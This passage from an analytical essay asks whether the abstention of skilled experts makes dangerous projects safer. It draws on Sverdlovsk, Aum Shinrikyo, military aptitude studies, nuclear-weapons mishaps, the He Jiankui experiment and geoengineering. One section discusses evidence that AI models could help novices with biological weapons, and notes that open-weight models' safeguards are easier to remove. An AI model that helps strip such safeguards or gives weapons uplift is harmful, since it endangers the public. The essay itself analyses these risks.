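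*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes two visits to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, in 1992 and 1993. Local officials told the researchers that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The researchers instead used a government list of families who were due compensation, names on gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and relatives. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

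They then worked out where 66 of these patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of the 57 lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip that day and seldom did so again that month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 km away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 into the air, most likely on 2 April.

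Later accounts agree that the cause was a missing filter, but differ on the details. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in the exhaust system. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that the machines then ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the leak to a miscommunication about a filter that staff had removed for cleaning. None of these accounts attributes the accident to a lack of scientific training. Having a brilliant biologist on the staff might not have prevented it unless someone was also responsible for checking the filter before the machines started.

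Alibekov also said that if the wind had blown towards the rest of the city, hundreds of thousands of people might have died. That estimate is probably far too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the leak, about 1% to 2% of the workers fell ill. The same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and the anthrax drifted in a narrow band that could not have covered the city evenly. Even so, a different wind could have made the accident much worse.

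### What the concealment cost

The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have raised awkward questions about what Compound 19 was making. The military did not even tell the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known they were treating anthrax.

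According to Meselson and colleagues, doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the probable leak. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, and at least 41 died later. Health workers then gave antibiotics to patients' households and later vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. An honest warning on 2 April would have let them start more than a week earlier, though nobody can say how many of the 66 people who died would have lived.

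In May 1992 newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that "our military developments were the cause". Even then, the head of a committee Yeltsin had created to oversee disarmament doubted it. The number of deaths is still uncertain. Witnesses have claimed about 105, and a figure in one article was as high as a thousand.

### Would a less skilled programme have killed fewer people?

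| | Aum's biological work | Aum's chemical work | Soviet work at Sverdlovsk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | Virologist working with bacteria | Trained chemist, little experience | State programme with trained specialists |
| Deaths from attacks | None known | 21 or 22 | None known |
| Worst known accident | Members exposed, none reported ill | Members probably poisoned | At least 66 deaths |
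| Relations with the state | Feared police raids | Feared police raids | The state ran and protected it |

Expertise seems to have made the Soviet programme's accident deadlier, because its anthrax was lethal. If Compound 19 had been making something as weak as Aum's supposed anthrax, the leak caused by the missing filter would probably have harmed nobody.

The Soviet programme was also much bigger, but having more material to leak can't explain the difference. Danzig and his colleagues estimated that Aum made about 450 tonnes of its botulinum liquid, and it deliberately sprayed large volumes of this around Tokyo without hurting anyone. However, a government could pay for many specialists, good equipment and years of practice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scientists' skill from the effect of everything the state bought for them.

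State protection is harder to discount. The Soviet laboratory did not have to dismantle its equipment whenever the police made an arrest, so it had time to become capable. Protection also let the army hide the leak from doctors, which probably raised the number of deaths, so some of the 66 may have died because of the programme's secrecy rather than its scientific ability. A less skilled laboratory with the same protection could have hidden its accidents just as well, but they would have been less deadly.

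The evidence can't show that Aum had more accidents because its people were less skilled. Danzig's team learned about Aum's mishaps from former members, who had little left to hide. Meselson's team did no interviews inside Compound 19, where minor accidents could have been common without outsiders hearing about them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, but considers it nearly certain that there were others. One alleged case is a virus leak in the Russian town of Oblivskaya in 1999.

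A group may be most dangerous when it has enough skill to make a deadly agent but not enough to contain it reliably. Aum's sarin programme probably reached that point. Removing specialists from a programme like the Soviet one could make it more dangerous if the remaining staff could still make the agent but not handle it safely, though it would make the programme safer if they could no longer make an agent that worked.

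A group's intentions also matter. The Soviet Union's biological weapons were far more capable than Aum's, but there is no confirmed case of their use in war. Aum wanted to kill as many people as it could, and kept trying until it found a weapon it could make.

### Can AI replace the missing experience?

If AI could teach people the skills that Aum lacked, keeping specialists away from such a group would protect the public less. In January 2024, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that AI would overcome this lack of skills, arguing that new tools create new problems, which take new kinds of expertise to solve.

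AI developers have since become less confident about that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Beginners would normally get this kind of help from an experienced colleague, so the result weakens the argument from tacit knowledge more than a good score on a textbook examination would.

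These findings don't refute the argument. A model that gives good written advice cannot give a beginner manual skill, and a beginner may not notice the detail that the model needs in order to help. Failing to rule out a danger also doesn't show that it exists. But the findings concern models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

AI advice might also prevent some accidents, for example by warning an inexperienced group that its precautions are inadequate. With a group like Aum, this could put other people in more danger, because the group's own accidents might have helped stop it. A model that refuses to help has much the same effect as a specialist who refuses to join. The group may then look for a replacement, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards are easier to remove.

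## Does better staff make dangerous work safer, or does management matter more?

More scientific skill might not have prevented the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but one accident can't show how much safer a project becomes when it hires more capable people. Ideally, researchers would give people of different ability the same dangerous job under the same managers. The American armed forces come fairly close to this. Every recruit takes the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures verbal and mathematical skill, and researchers can compare the scores with how soldiers later perform.

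### Test scores and simulated battles

Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense*, had 315 soldiers fight air battles on a simulator of the Patriot, an American system that uses radar and missiles to shoot down aircraft. The group comprised 218 soldiers from Patriot units and 97 trainees. The researchers recorded how many enemy aircraft each soldier destroyed, how many hits the defended sites took and how many missiles the soldier used. They then estimated the effect of test scores on these results, allowing for experience, recent simulator practice and whether the soldier was based overseas.

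Soldiers with higher scores generally did better on all three measures. Scoring one category higher on the armed forces' scale helped at least as much as an extra year of experience. *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, a 2005 review by RAND, the research organisation that ran the study, gives the underlying estimates. Soldiers who scored 20 percentile points higher did 0.28 standard deviations better at surviving the battle, compared with 0.18 for an extra year of experience.

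*Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (Winkler, Fernandez and Polich, 1992) found larger differences when teams of three soldiers had to set up and repair communications equipment. The table shows predictions from both studies.

| Test category (percentiles) | Hits on defended sites (of 28) | Enemy aircraft destroyed (of 78) | Signal teams that get the system working | Trainee signal teams that find three or more faults |
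| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (93–99) | 10 | 53 | 89% | 66% |
| II (65–92) | 11 | 51 | 80% | 49% |
| IIIA (50–64) | 12 | 48 | 63% | 29% |
| IIIB (31–49) | 13 | 45 | 47% | 17% |
| IV (10–30) | 14 | 42 | 29% | 9% |

These figures give a rough idea of how much screening could raise a project's failure rate. In the earlier example, a project that had to choose 100 staff from 420 willing applicants instead of 1,000 lost 0.45 standard deviations of ability, which is about the drop from the middle of category IIIA to the middle of IIIB. With that drop, the share of signal teams that fail to get their system working rises from 37% to 53%, a relative increase of 43%. The Patriot results change much less, with 8% more hits on defended sites and 6% fewer enemy aircraft destroyed. The effect of ability depends heavily on the task, and nobody knows whether a research laboratory would be more like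 the signal teams or the Patriot operators.

Ability also made less difference in some conditions. In a battalion-level scenario, Patriot operators with higher scores destroyed more aircraft but were not clearly better at protecting sites or saving missiles. *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* (Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek, 2019) describes Army research on tank crews. High scorers shot much better than low scorers in the M-60 tank, but the two groups did almost equally well in the newer M-1, probably because it was easier to use. Another study found that test scores predicted performance among new soldiers but not among those with at least 20 months of experience.

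Horowitz and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons. The armed forces use test scores to assign jobs, so low scorers in demanding jobs may have other strengths that helped them get those jobs. Low scorers who stay for years may also be unusually good at their work. Both effects would make ability look less important than it is.

### Crews and captains

A 1991 study of US warships, which RAND also summarises, directly compared the effects of crews and captains on the estimated share of time that ships were free of equipment failures. The table compares ships one standard deviation above and below the average on each characteristic.

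| | Knox-class frigates | Adams-class destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More of the required crew, or less | 76% or 64% | 63% or 38% |
| Few new crew members, or many | 74% or 66% | 56% or 46% |
| Captain long in post, or recently arrived | 73% or 68% | 69% or 33% |

Crew turnover mattered slightly more than the captain's time in post on the frigates, but far less on the destroyers. In both classes, having too few people did more damage than having many new ones. If the same is true of a weapons laboratory, refusals would do the most harm when they leave posts empty, and less when the project fills those posts with less experienced people. However, a captain's time in post is only a crude measure of good management, and equipment failures are not the same as accidents.

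The outcomes that RAND reports from the simulated battles all concern beating the enemy, so they leave out the most important kind of mistake Patriot crews have made in war, which is shooting down friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. They successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine of them, but in the other two they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as missiles. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the main human failing was that crews had lost effective control of the system, so the software determined when to fire. More expert crews might have questioned the software, and investigators did want the Army to reconsider how much expertise the job needed. But the Army had decided how to train the crews and how far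 to rely on automation.

### Six warheads on the wrong aircraft

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how this happened. The Air Force was moving cruise missiles, without their warheads, in racks of six. Staff at Minot changed which racks they planned to send but did not update the document the crews worked from, so the crews collected a rack that still had its warheads.

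Four groups should have discovered the mistake. The crew that opened the store did not check the missiles properly, and the crew that towed them to the aircraft, the crew chief who accepted them and the airmen who flew them did not do their checks. At Barksdale the towing crew followed the procedure and found the warheads at once.

The checks had been getting weaker for years. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, but to save time, crews had begun hitching up the trailer before it was finished. Minot had once marked missiles without warheads by putting signs on several sides of the rack and orange cones around it. By 2007 it used one sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it still required this for the warheads of its land-based missiles. Some airmen did not think an instruction to "verify"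 the payload meant they had to look at it.

None of these checks required much intelligence. The Barksdale crew served in the same Air Force and presumably had similar training, so the obvious difference is that it followed the checklist. One success is weak evidence that Barksdale was a better-run base, but it shows that ordinary crews could do the job.

The defence secretary, Robert Gates, learned in 2008 that the Air Force had also sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan by mistake. He removed the service's civilian head and its top general, and asked James Schlesinger, one of his predecessors, to lead a review. The resulting *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008) blamed the Air Force's leaders above all. They had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and between 1990 and 2007 the budget for strategic forces fell by about 65% after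 inflation. In 1992, 10 of a bomber crew's 12 training flights were for nuclear missions. By 2006, crews commonly reached their new units qualified only for conventional missions. Inspectors had almost stopped arriving unannounced, so units prepared hard for each inspection and relaxed afterwards.

The task force also found signs that ambitious people had reason to avoid nuclear work. Promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 4% to 14% below the Air Force average. The Defense Science Board had warned ten years earlier that the best people would have little incentive to enter the field. An AI project with a bad reputation might lose people in a similar way, though people avoided nuclear work because it had become unimportant, not because they thought it was wrong.

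The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* complained that the task force had moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. Gates had asked it for advice on both handling the weapons safely and making the deterrent more credible. The second aim gave the task force a reason to blame the problems on declining interest in nuclear weapons. But the US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008), which was less critical of the service and judged its nuclear safety and security to be sound, also concluded that declining experience had weakened the service's expertise.

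### Cheating at Malmstrom

Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana are responsible for 150 nuclear missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that many of them had shared answers to their monthly knowledge tests. *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that investigators implicated 91 officers and eventually concluded that 79 had cheated or had known about the cheating and kept quiet. The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the missile wing resign.

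The pass mark was 90%, but many officers thought they needed 100% to be promoted. WFAE (2014), a public radio station, reported that they wanted high scores to become instructors and escape an unglamorous job. In *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force* (Garamone, 2014), Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, said officers had repeatedly told her that the demand for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress". The pressure made the tests useless to managers, because a perfect score no longer showed that an officer knew the answers.

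The investigators blamed commanders who demanded perfection but tolerated rule-bending. The Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reported that 60% of missile officers in their survey agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew about improper behaviour. Instructors at the training school had taught students to expect help with tests. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had probably learned to cheat from more senior colleagues. Fujii-Takamoto (2016), in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force*, also rejects the idea that Malmstrom simply had a bad batch of officers, and attributes the cheating to almost 25 years of neglect.

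Morale was bad too. When investigators spoke to a group of 15 trainees, none wanted to be a missile officer. The armed forces can order people to do such work, so an unpopular mission can still get enough staff, though perhaps capable people who want to leave.

### Can anyone separate staff, morale and leadership?

I think poor leadership is the best-supported explanation, because the leaders' decisions about money, training and promotion came first and help explain the loss of skill and morale. But these causes also strengthen each other. When leaders neglect a mission, ambitious people avoid it, and a generation later there are fewer experienced people to lead it. Schlesinger's task force relied mainly on interviews and documents, which could not show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that would require comparing bases with equally able staff but different commanders.

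Experienced reviewers can also misjudge an organisation. Larry Welch, a retired general, led the Defense Science Board's investigation of Minot, which found that the land-based missile force had stayed tightly focused on its mission. PBS's *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (2014) reports that another group under Welch described the nuclear Air Force as "thoroughly professional, disciplined" in April 2013. The cheating came to light within a year, and only because investigators looking into drug use read some officers' text messages. If well-informed insiders can miss a problem this large, outsiders have little chance of judging a secret AI laboratory accurately by its reputation.

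### The most talented staff in the world

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had an exceptional group of physicists. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller and two colleagues later wrote a fuller analysis and found that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

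No checklist could have protected the project from the danger that the bomb would ignite the air, because somebody had to think of that danger first. A weaker team might have tested the bomb without considering it. That team would have avoided disaster only because the physics happened to make ignition impossible.

The same laboratory was careless about a danger that everyone there understood. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, stacking heavy metal bricks around a plutonium core. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the core and brought it close to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the stack, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules, but nine months later Louis Slotin, one of its most experienced people at this work, lowered a beryllium shell over the same core while holding up one edge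 with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin received a fatal dose and died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received smaller doses.

Slotin was knowledgeable, and his long record of success may have made him bolder. Enrico Fermi is said to have warned him that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos banned doing such experiments by hand and had its staff run them by remote control from a safe distance, which protected both reckless and careful scientists.

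Secrecy created another danger at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. Richard Feynman later recalled that the plant's staff were storing uranium in solution without knowing that water makes a chain reaction easier to start. The Army had not told them how the bomb worked. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, noticed the risk, and Feynman then went to explain the physics and help make the plant safe.

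### The explosion at Mayak

Mayak, in the Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Some of the country's best physicists and chemists worked there under Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head. Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, supervised the project. Managers wanted plutonium quickly and accepted enormous risks to get it. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. When fuel channels in the first reactor corroded that year, Kurchatov joined the staff sorting through the radioactive fuel so that production could restart.

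The plant later stored its most radioactive waste in underground steel tanks, which needed constant cooling. One tank's cooling failed and nobody repaired it, and the warning instruments did not work properly. The water gradually evaporated, leaving dry salts that grew hotter until they exploded on 29 September 1957. The blast threw off a concrete lid weighing about 160 tonnes. Radioactive dust fell across thousands of square kilometres, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people from their homes, many of them months after the explosion. The Soviet government did not publicly admit what had happened until 1989.

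Kurchatov's scientists knew that radioactive waste produces heat, which is why the tanks had cooling. More talent might have produced a better tank, but the plant also needed someone who would notice the broken cooling and had the authority to insist on repairs. In the formula for accidental harm, Mayak had both very high capability and a high failure rate. Germany's careless reactor project was never capable enough to cause an accident on this scale.

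Skilled staff sometimes insist on caution and managers overrule them. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in cold weather, because rubber seals in the boosters might fail. Better engineers would have given the same advice, but the company's managers reversed the recommendation under pressure from NASA. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died.

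### Hard selection and strict control

The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since the 1950s and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme for more than 30 years, personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join and rejected many who had excellent records. Those he accepted spent months in the classroom and more months running a real reactor on land before they served at sea.

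Rickover controlled the work as strictly as he chose the staff. One office was responsible for designing the reactors, approving their parts, and training and inspecting the crews. Commanders at sea had to report problems to him directly, and examiners regularly tested crews on simulated emergencies. Since 1982 the programme's director has normally served for eight years, long enough to deal with the results of earlier decisions. By contrast, Schlesinger's task force found that no senior leader in the Air Force was responsible for the nuclear mission.

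The Soviet navy also had clever engineers, but it built submarines in a hurry and had several deadly reactor accidents. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant. It had no backup cooling system, so crew members improvised one in a highly radioactive compartment, and eight of them died within weeks.

We can't tell from the American record whether selection or control mattered more, because Rickover insisted on both and also had plenty of money. Selection and control also didn't prevent every failure. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy thought the most likely cause was a leak that led the reactor to shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to reach the surface. The reactor probably shut down as designed, but the restart procedure took too long, and Rickover's office later changed it.

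Naval reactor staff have cheated too. In February 2014, weeks after the Malmstrom scandal, the Navy announced that instructors at its reactor school in South Carolina had shared test answers. It later expelled at least 34 sailors. Strict selection had not kept dishonest people out, but the Navy learned of the cheating because a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

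The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems neither good staff nor good managers could prevent every disaster. He developed this idea, known as normal accident theory, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The systems he had in mind are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody expects. They are also tightly coupled, so each failure quickly causes another and operators have no time to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds complexity.

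Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features this school credits for their safety, including backup systems, constant training, learning from near-misses and recruiting people who support a culture of safety. These organisations also let the people closest to a danger act without waiting for permission. Rickover's programme fits most of the list, though it was much more centralised than the theory recommends.

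In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the arsenal had strict discipline, many backups and no accidental nuclear explosion. In formerly secret archives he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

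Backups could themselves be dangerous. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs was circling near Thule in Greenland, partly to report whether the early-warning radar there was still working. A crew member had put foam cushions beside a heating vent. They caught fire, and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, American commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

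Sagan also found that staff hid mistakes. At Malmstrom in 1962, officers altered their missile system so that they could launch without the usual safeguards, and someone later changed the evidence to keep this from senior commanders. These crews belonged to the proud, well-funded nuclear force whose decline Schlesinger's task force later regretted. Their high status and good morale did not stop them from breaking the rules, and in a crisis their eagerness to be ready may have encouraged it.

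Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) replies that people can read the same near-misses as proof of good luck or of strong defences. The officer on the runway did what a high-reliability organisation would want. The altered evidence at Malmstrom is harder to reconcile with high-reliability theory, because an organisation can't learn from mistakes that its staff conceal.

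### Designing the danger out

Leveson and colleagues think both schools pay too little attention to design. Air traffic control is safe partly because engineers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Adding backups is often one of the least effective ways to make a system safe. Challenger's backup seal made managers more confident about launching, but the first seal's failure caused the backup to fail too. Removing the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, is usually better and cheaper.

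This suggests that skilled people contribute most to safety when they design a system or look for unforeseen dangers. Once the dangers are familiar, training and strict procedures can make up for much of the difference in ability between operators, as the M-1 tank may have done for its crews. A project that loses its best designers could be left with a hazard that diligent operators cannot remove. If it loses operators instead, it can usually train others, if its managers are willing to spend the time and money.

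An AI laboratory probably depends more on exceptional people than a submarine does. Naval engineers understood their reactors well enough to write procedures for most emergencies. Nobody yet understands large AI models that well, so a laboratory also needs people who can recognise a new kind of failure. Their skill will protect others only if managers let them delay a release when they find one.

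## What happens in civilian science when mainstream researchers abstain?

Managers at a nuclear laboratory can stop a dangerous experiment, but in civilian science often nobody can. When most researchers in a field decide that a project is too risky, a group that disagrees can still go ahead if it has the skill and the money.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why too many harmful projects go ahead when any one group can act alone, even if everyone means well. Suppose several groups could each do something that would affect the whole world, and each acts if it estimates that the good would outweigh the harm. Some groups will overestimate the net benefit and others will underestimate it. Because one group is enough, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Similarly, the winner of an auction is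 often the bidder who most overestimated what the object is worth.

### When the least cautious group decides

In the model, each group's estimate is the project's true value V plus a random error. If V is negative and each group has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the chance that at least one of N groups goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is then 29% with two groups, 58% with five and 97% with 20.

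Some research groups are more cautious than others. Suppose eight cautious groups each have a 1% chance of going ahead with the work, and two bold groups each have a 30% chance. The chance that none goes ahead is 0.99⁸ × 0.7² = 0.45, so the chance that at least one does is 55%. If all eight cautious groups abstain, that chance falls only to 51%.

| What changes | Chance that somebody goes ahead | Average wait, if these are yearly chances |
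| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55% | 1.8 years |
| The eight cautious groups renounce the work | 51% | 2.0 years |
| One bold group renounces it | 35% | 2.8 years |
| Both bold groups renounce it | 8% | 13 years |
| The cautious groups renounce it and each bold group's chance halves | 28% | 3.6 years |

The eight renunciations delay the project by only about seven weeks on average. This assumes the bold groups are unaffected by what the others do. If they depend on the cautious groups for trained staff, published results or respectability, their chances will fall too. But they may also see the reduced competition as an opportunity. A rise in each bold group's chance from 30% to 33% would cancel the benefit of all eight renunciations.

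The bold groups may just be worse at judging risk, rather than selfish. If V is −1, a group whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.43 would go ahead 1% of the time, and one whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.9 would go ahead 30% of the time. If people who judge risks badly also tend to do experiments badly, the first group to try something dangerous will often be one of the least competent. This would be true even if the more competent groups had never promised to stay out.

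Bostrom and colleagues think people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Such people could vote with everyone else able to do the work, or at least imagine how the vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where scientists broadly agreed on safety guidelines.

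Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission to argue that acting alone has usually done good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggest that scholars used to be too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone may have helped. I find the second reply more convincing for the past than for the present, since scientists now win prizes for being first.

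### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. This was germline editing, which makes changes that people can pass on to their children. The twins' father had HIV, and the edit was meant to disable CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to make such babies before the technique was safe and society broadly accepted it.

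Wang and Yang, two gene-editing researchers in China, found serious flaws in almost every part of the experiment (*Gene-edited babies*, 2019). It had no medical purpose, because fertility clinics could already help a man with HIV have healthy children. Some Europeans have a natural CCR5 mutation that protects them against most HIV, but the experiment produced different mutations with unknown effects. The evidence that losing CCR5 was safe included two simple behaviour tests on mice, one of which showed a possible difference that needed a larger study. Other scientists had already found that mice without the gene were more vulnerable to several viruses. Of the 19 embryos the team tested, 12 still had unedited copies of the gene. The team planned to monitor the children's health but gave no details of who would pay for it.

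One twin still has a working copy of CCR5, so she will have no extra protection against HIV, according to Scientific American. Both girls may also be mosaics, with different edits in different cells. If so, tests on a few cells from an embryo could not show what the rest of the child's body would contain. *MIT Technology Review* obtained the unpublished manuscript about the twins and printed excerpts in *China’s CRISPR babies* (2019). Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, read the manuscript and wrote in the magazine that He Jiankui had apparently not noticed extensive mosaicism in his own data. Zimmer reported in *CRISPR Scientists Slam Methods Used on Gene-Edited Babies* that other experts called the procedure "amateurish".

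He Jiankui was an outsider to China's gene-editing community. Wang and Yang said he had not been active in it, and they knew of no noteworthy papers by him on gene editing. He had pursued his plan secretly for two years, according to MIT Technology Review, so most experts saw the data only after the twins were born.

But He Jiankui did get some expert advice. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, later said he had told him in early 2018 not to go ahead. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, objected by email when he heard about the pregnancy that April, but stayed on as an adviser to one of He's companies until the news broke. Both knew enough to see what was wrong but had no authority over the experiment, and neither warned the public or anyone who did have authority over it.

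I don't think the work was poor because better scientists abstained. In 2018 nobody knew how to edit an embryo safely enough to make a baby. A more skilled scientist would have noticed the mosaicism and, I hope, stopped there. The experiment was bad partly because only someone who badly misjudged it would have attempted it.

Abstention helped delay further attempts to create gene-edited babies, but governments also enforced it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos. Since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that use such embryos. A third child was born from the original experiment in 2019, but by the end of 2025 no births from anyone else's experiments had been confirmed.

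By then companies had begun to enter the field. Lucas Harrington, who had trained with the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna, announced in 2025 that his company Preventive had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited diseases. The entrepreneur Cathy Tie and the geneticist Eriona Hysolli founded Manhattan Genomics. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was also interested in enhancing children. That May, three professional bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

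Harrington and Hysolli know far more about gene editing than He Jiankui did, and their companies promised to study safety before trying to make a baby. So although most experts remained reluctant, they did not leave the field to amateurs. The delay may also have improved any later attempt, because other scientists spent those years developing more precise ways to edit genes.

National bans can't guarantee the delay will last. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each country sets its own rules, the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it, and a company can move there.

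### Harvard's cancelled balloon flight

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. One well-studied method is to spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Solar geoengineering would not reduce the greenhouse gases that cause global warming, and temperatures could rise sharply if it stopped suddenly. Hundreds of researchers have signed an agreement that calls for ending public funding for research on it, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

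Two Harvard professors, David Keith and Frank Keutsch, wanted to study how such particles behave in the stratosphere. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) says their project, SCoPEx, would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind there. Harvard set up an external advisory committee for the project in 2019. The team never carried out its field tests, because environmentalists and Indigenous residents opposed them (Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* describes years of setbacks). The researchers suspended work in August 2023, and Keutsch gave up the experiment in March 2024. Shaw and Stock said in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard's other research on solar geoengineering would continue.

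Bostrom and colleagues describe a reverse of the unilateralist's curse, where a project needs everyone's agreement and the most pessimistic person can block it. SCoPEx was in roughly this position because it published its plans and sought advice. A team that launches a balloon without announcing it gives its opponents no chance to object. Public opposition can therefore stop careful projects while less careful ones continue.

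Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's geoengineering research programme, thought that when responsible researchers stay away they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors" (Temple, in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). But the two best-known private ventures started before Harvard ended the experiment, SCoPEx, so its end can't have created them. Make Sunsets launched its first balloons in 2022, and Stardust began raising money in 2023. SCoPEx's earlier setbacks may have encouraged them, but so may rising temperatures and investors' hopes of profit.

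### Make Sunsets and Stardust

Make Sunsets releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and pays for this by selling "cooling credits". It had only two people when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about its work in April 2025 (Inside Climate News, *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*). The investment bank Jefferies doubted that a market in such credits would work, because the cooling depends on the height, place and season of the release, and carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for decades after the sulphur is gone (Hiar, 2025, *Betting on climate failure, these investors could earn billions*).

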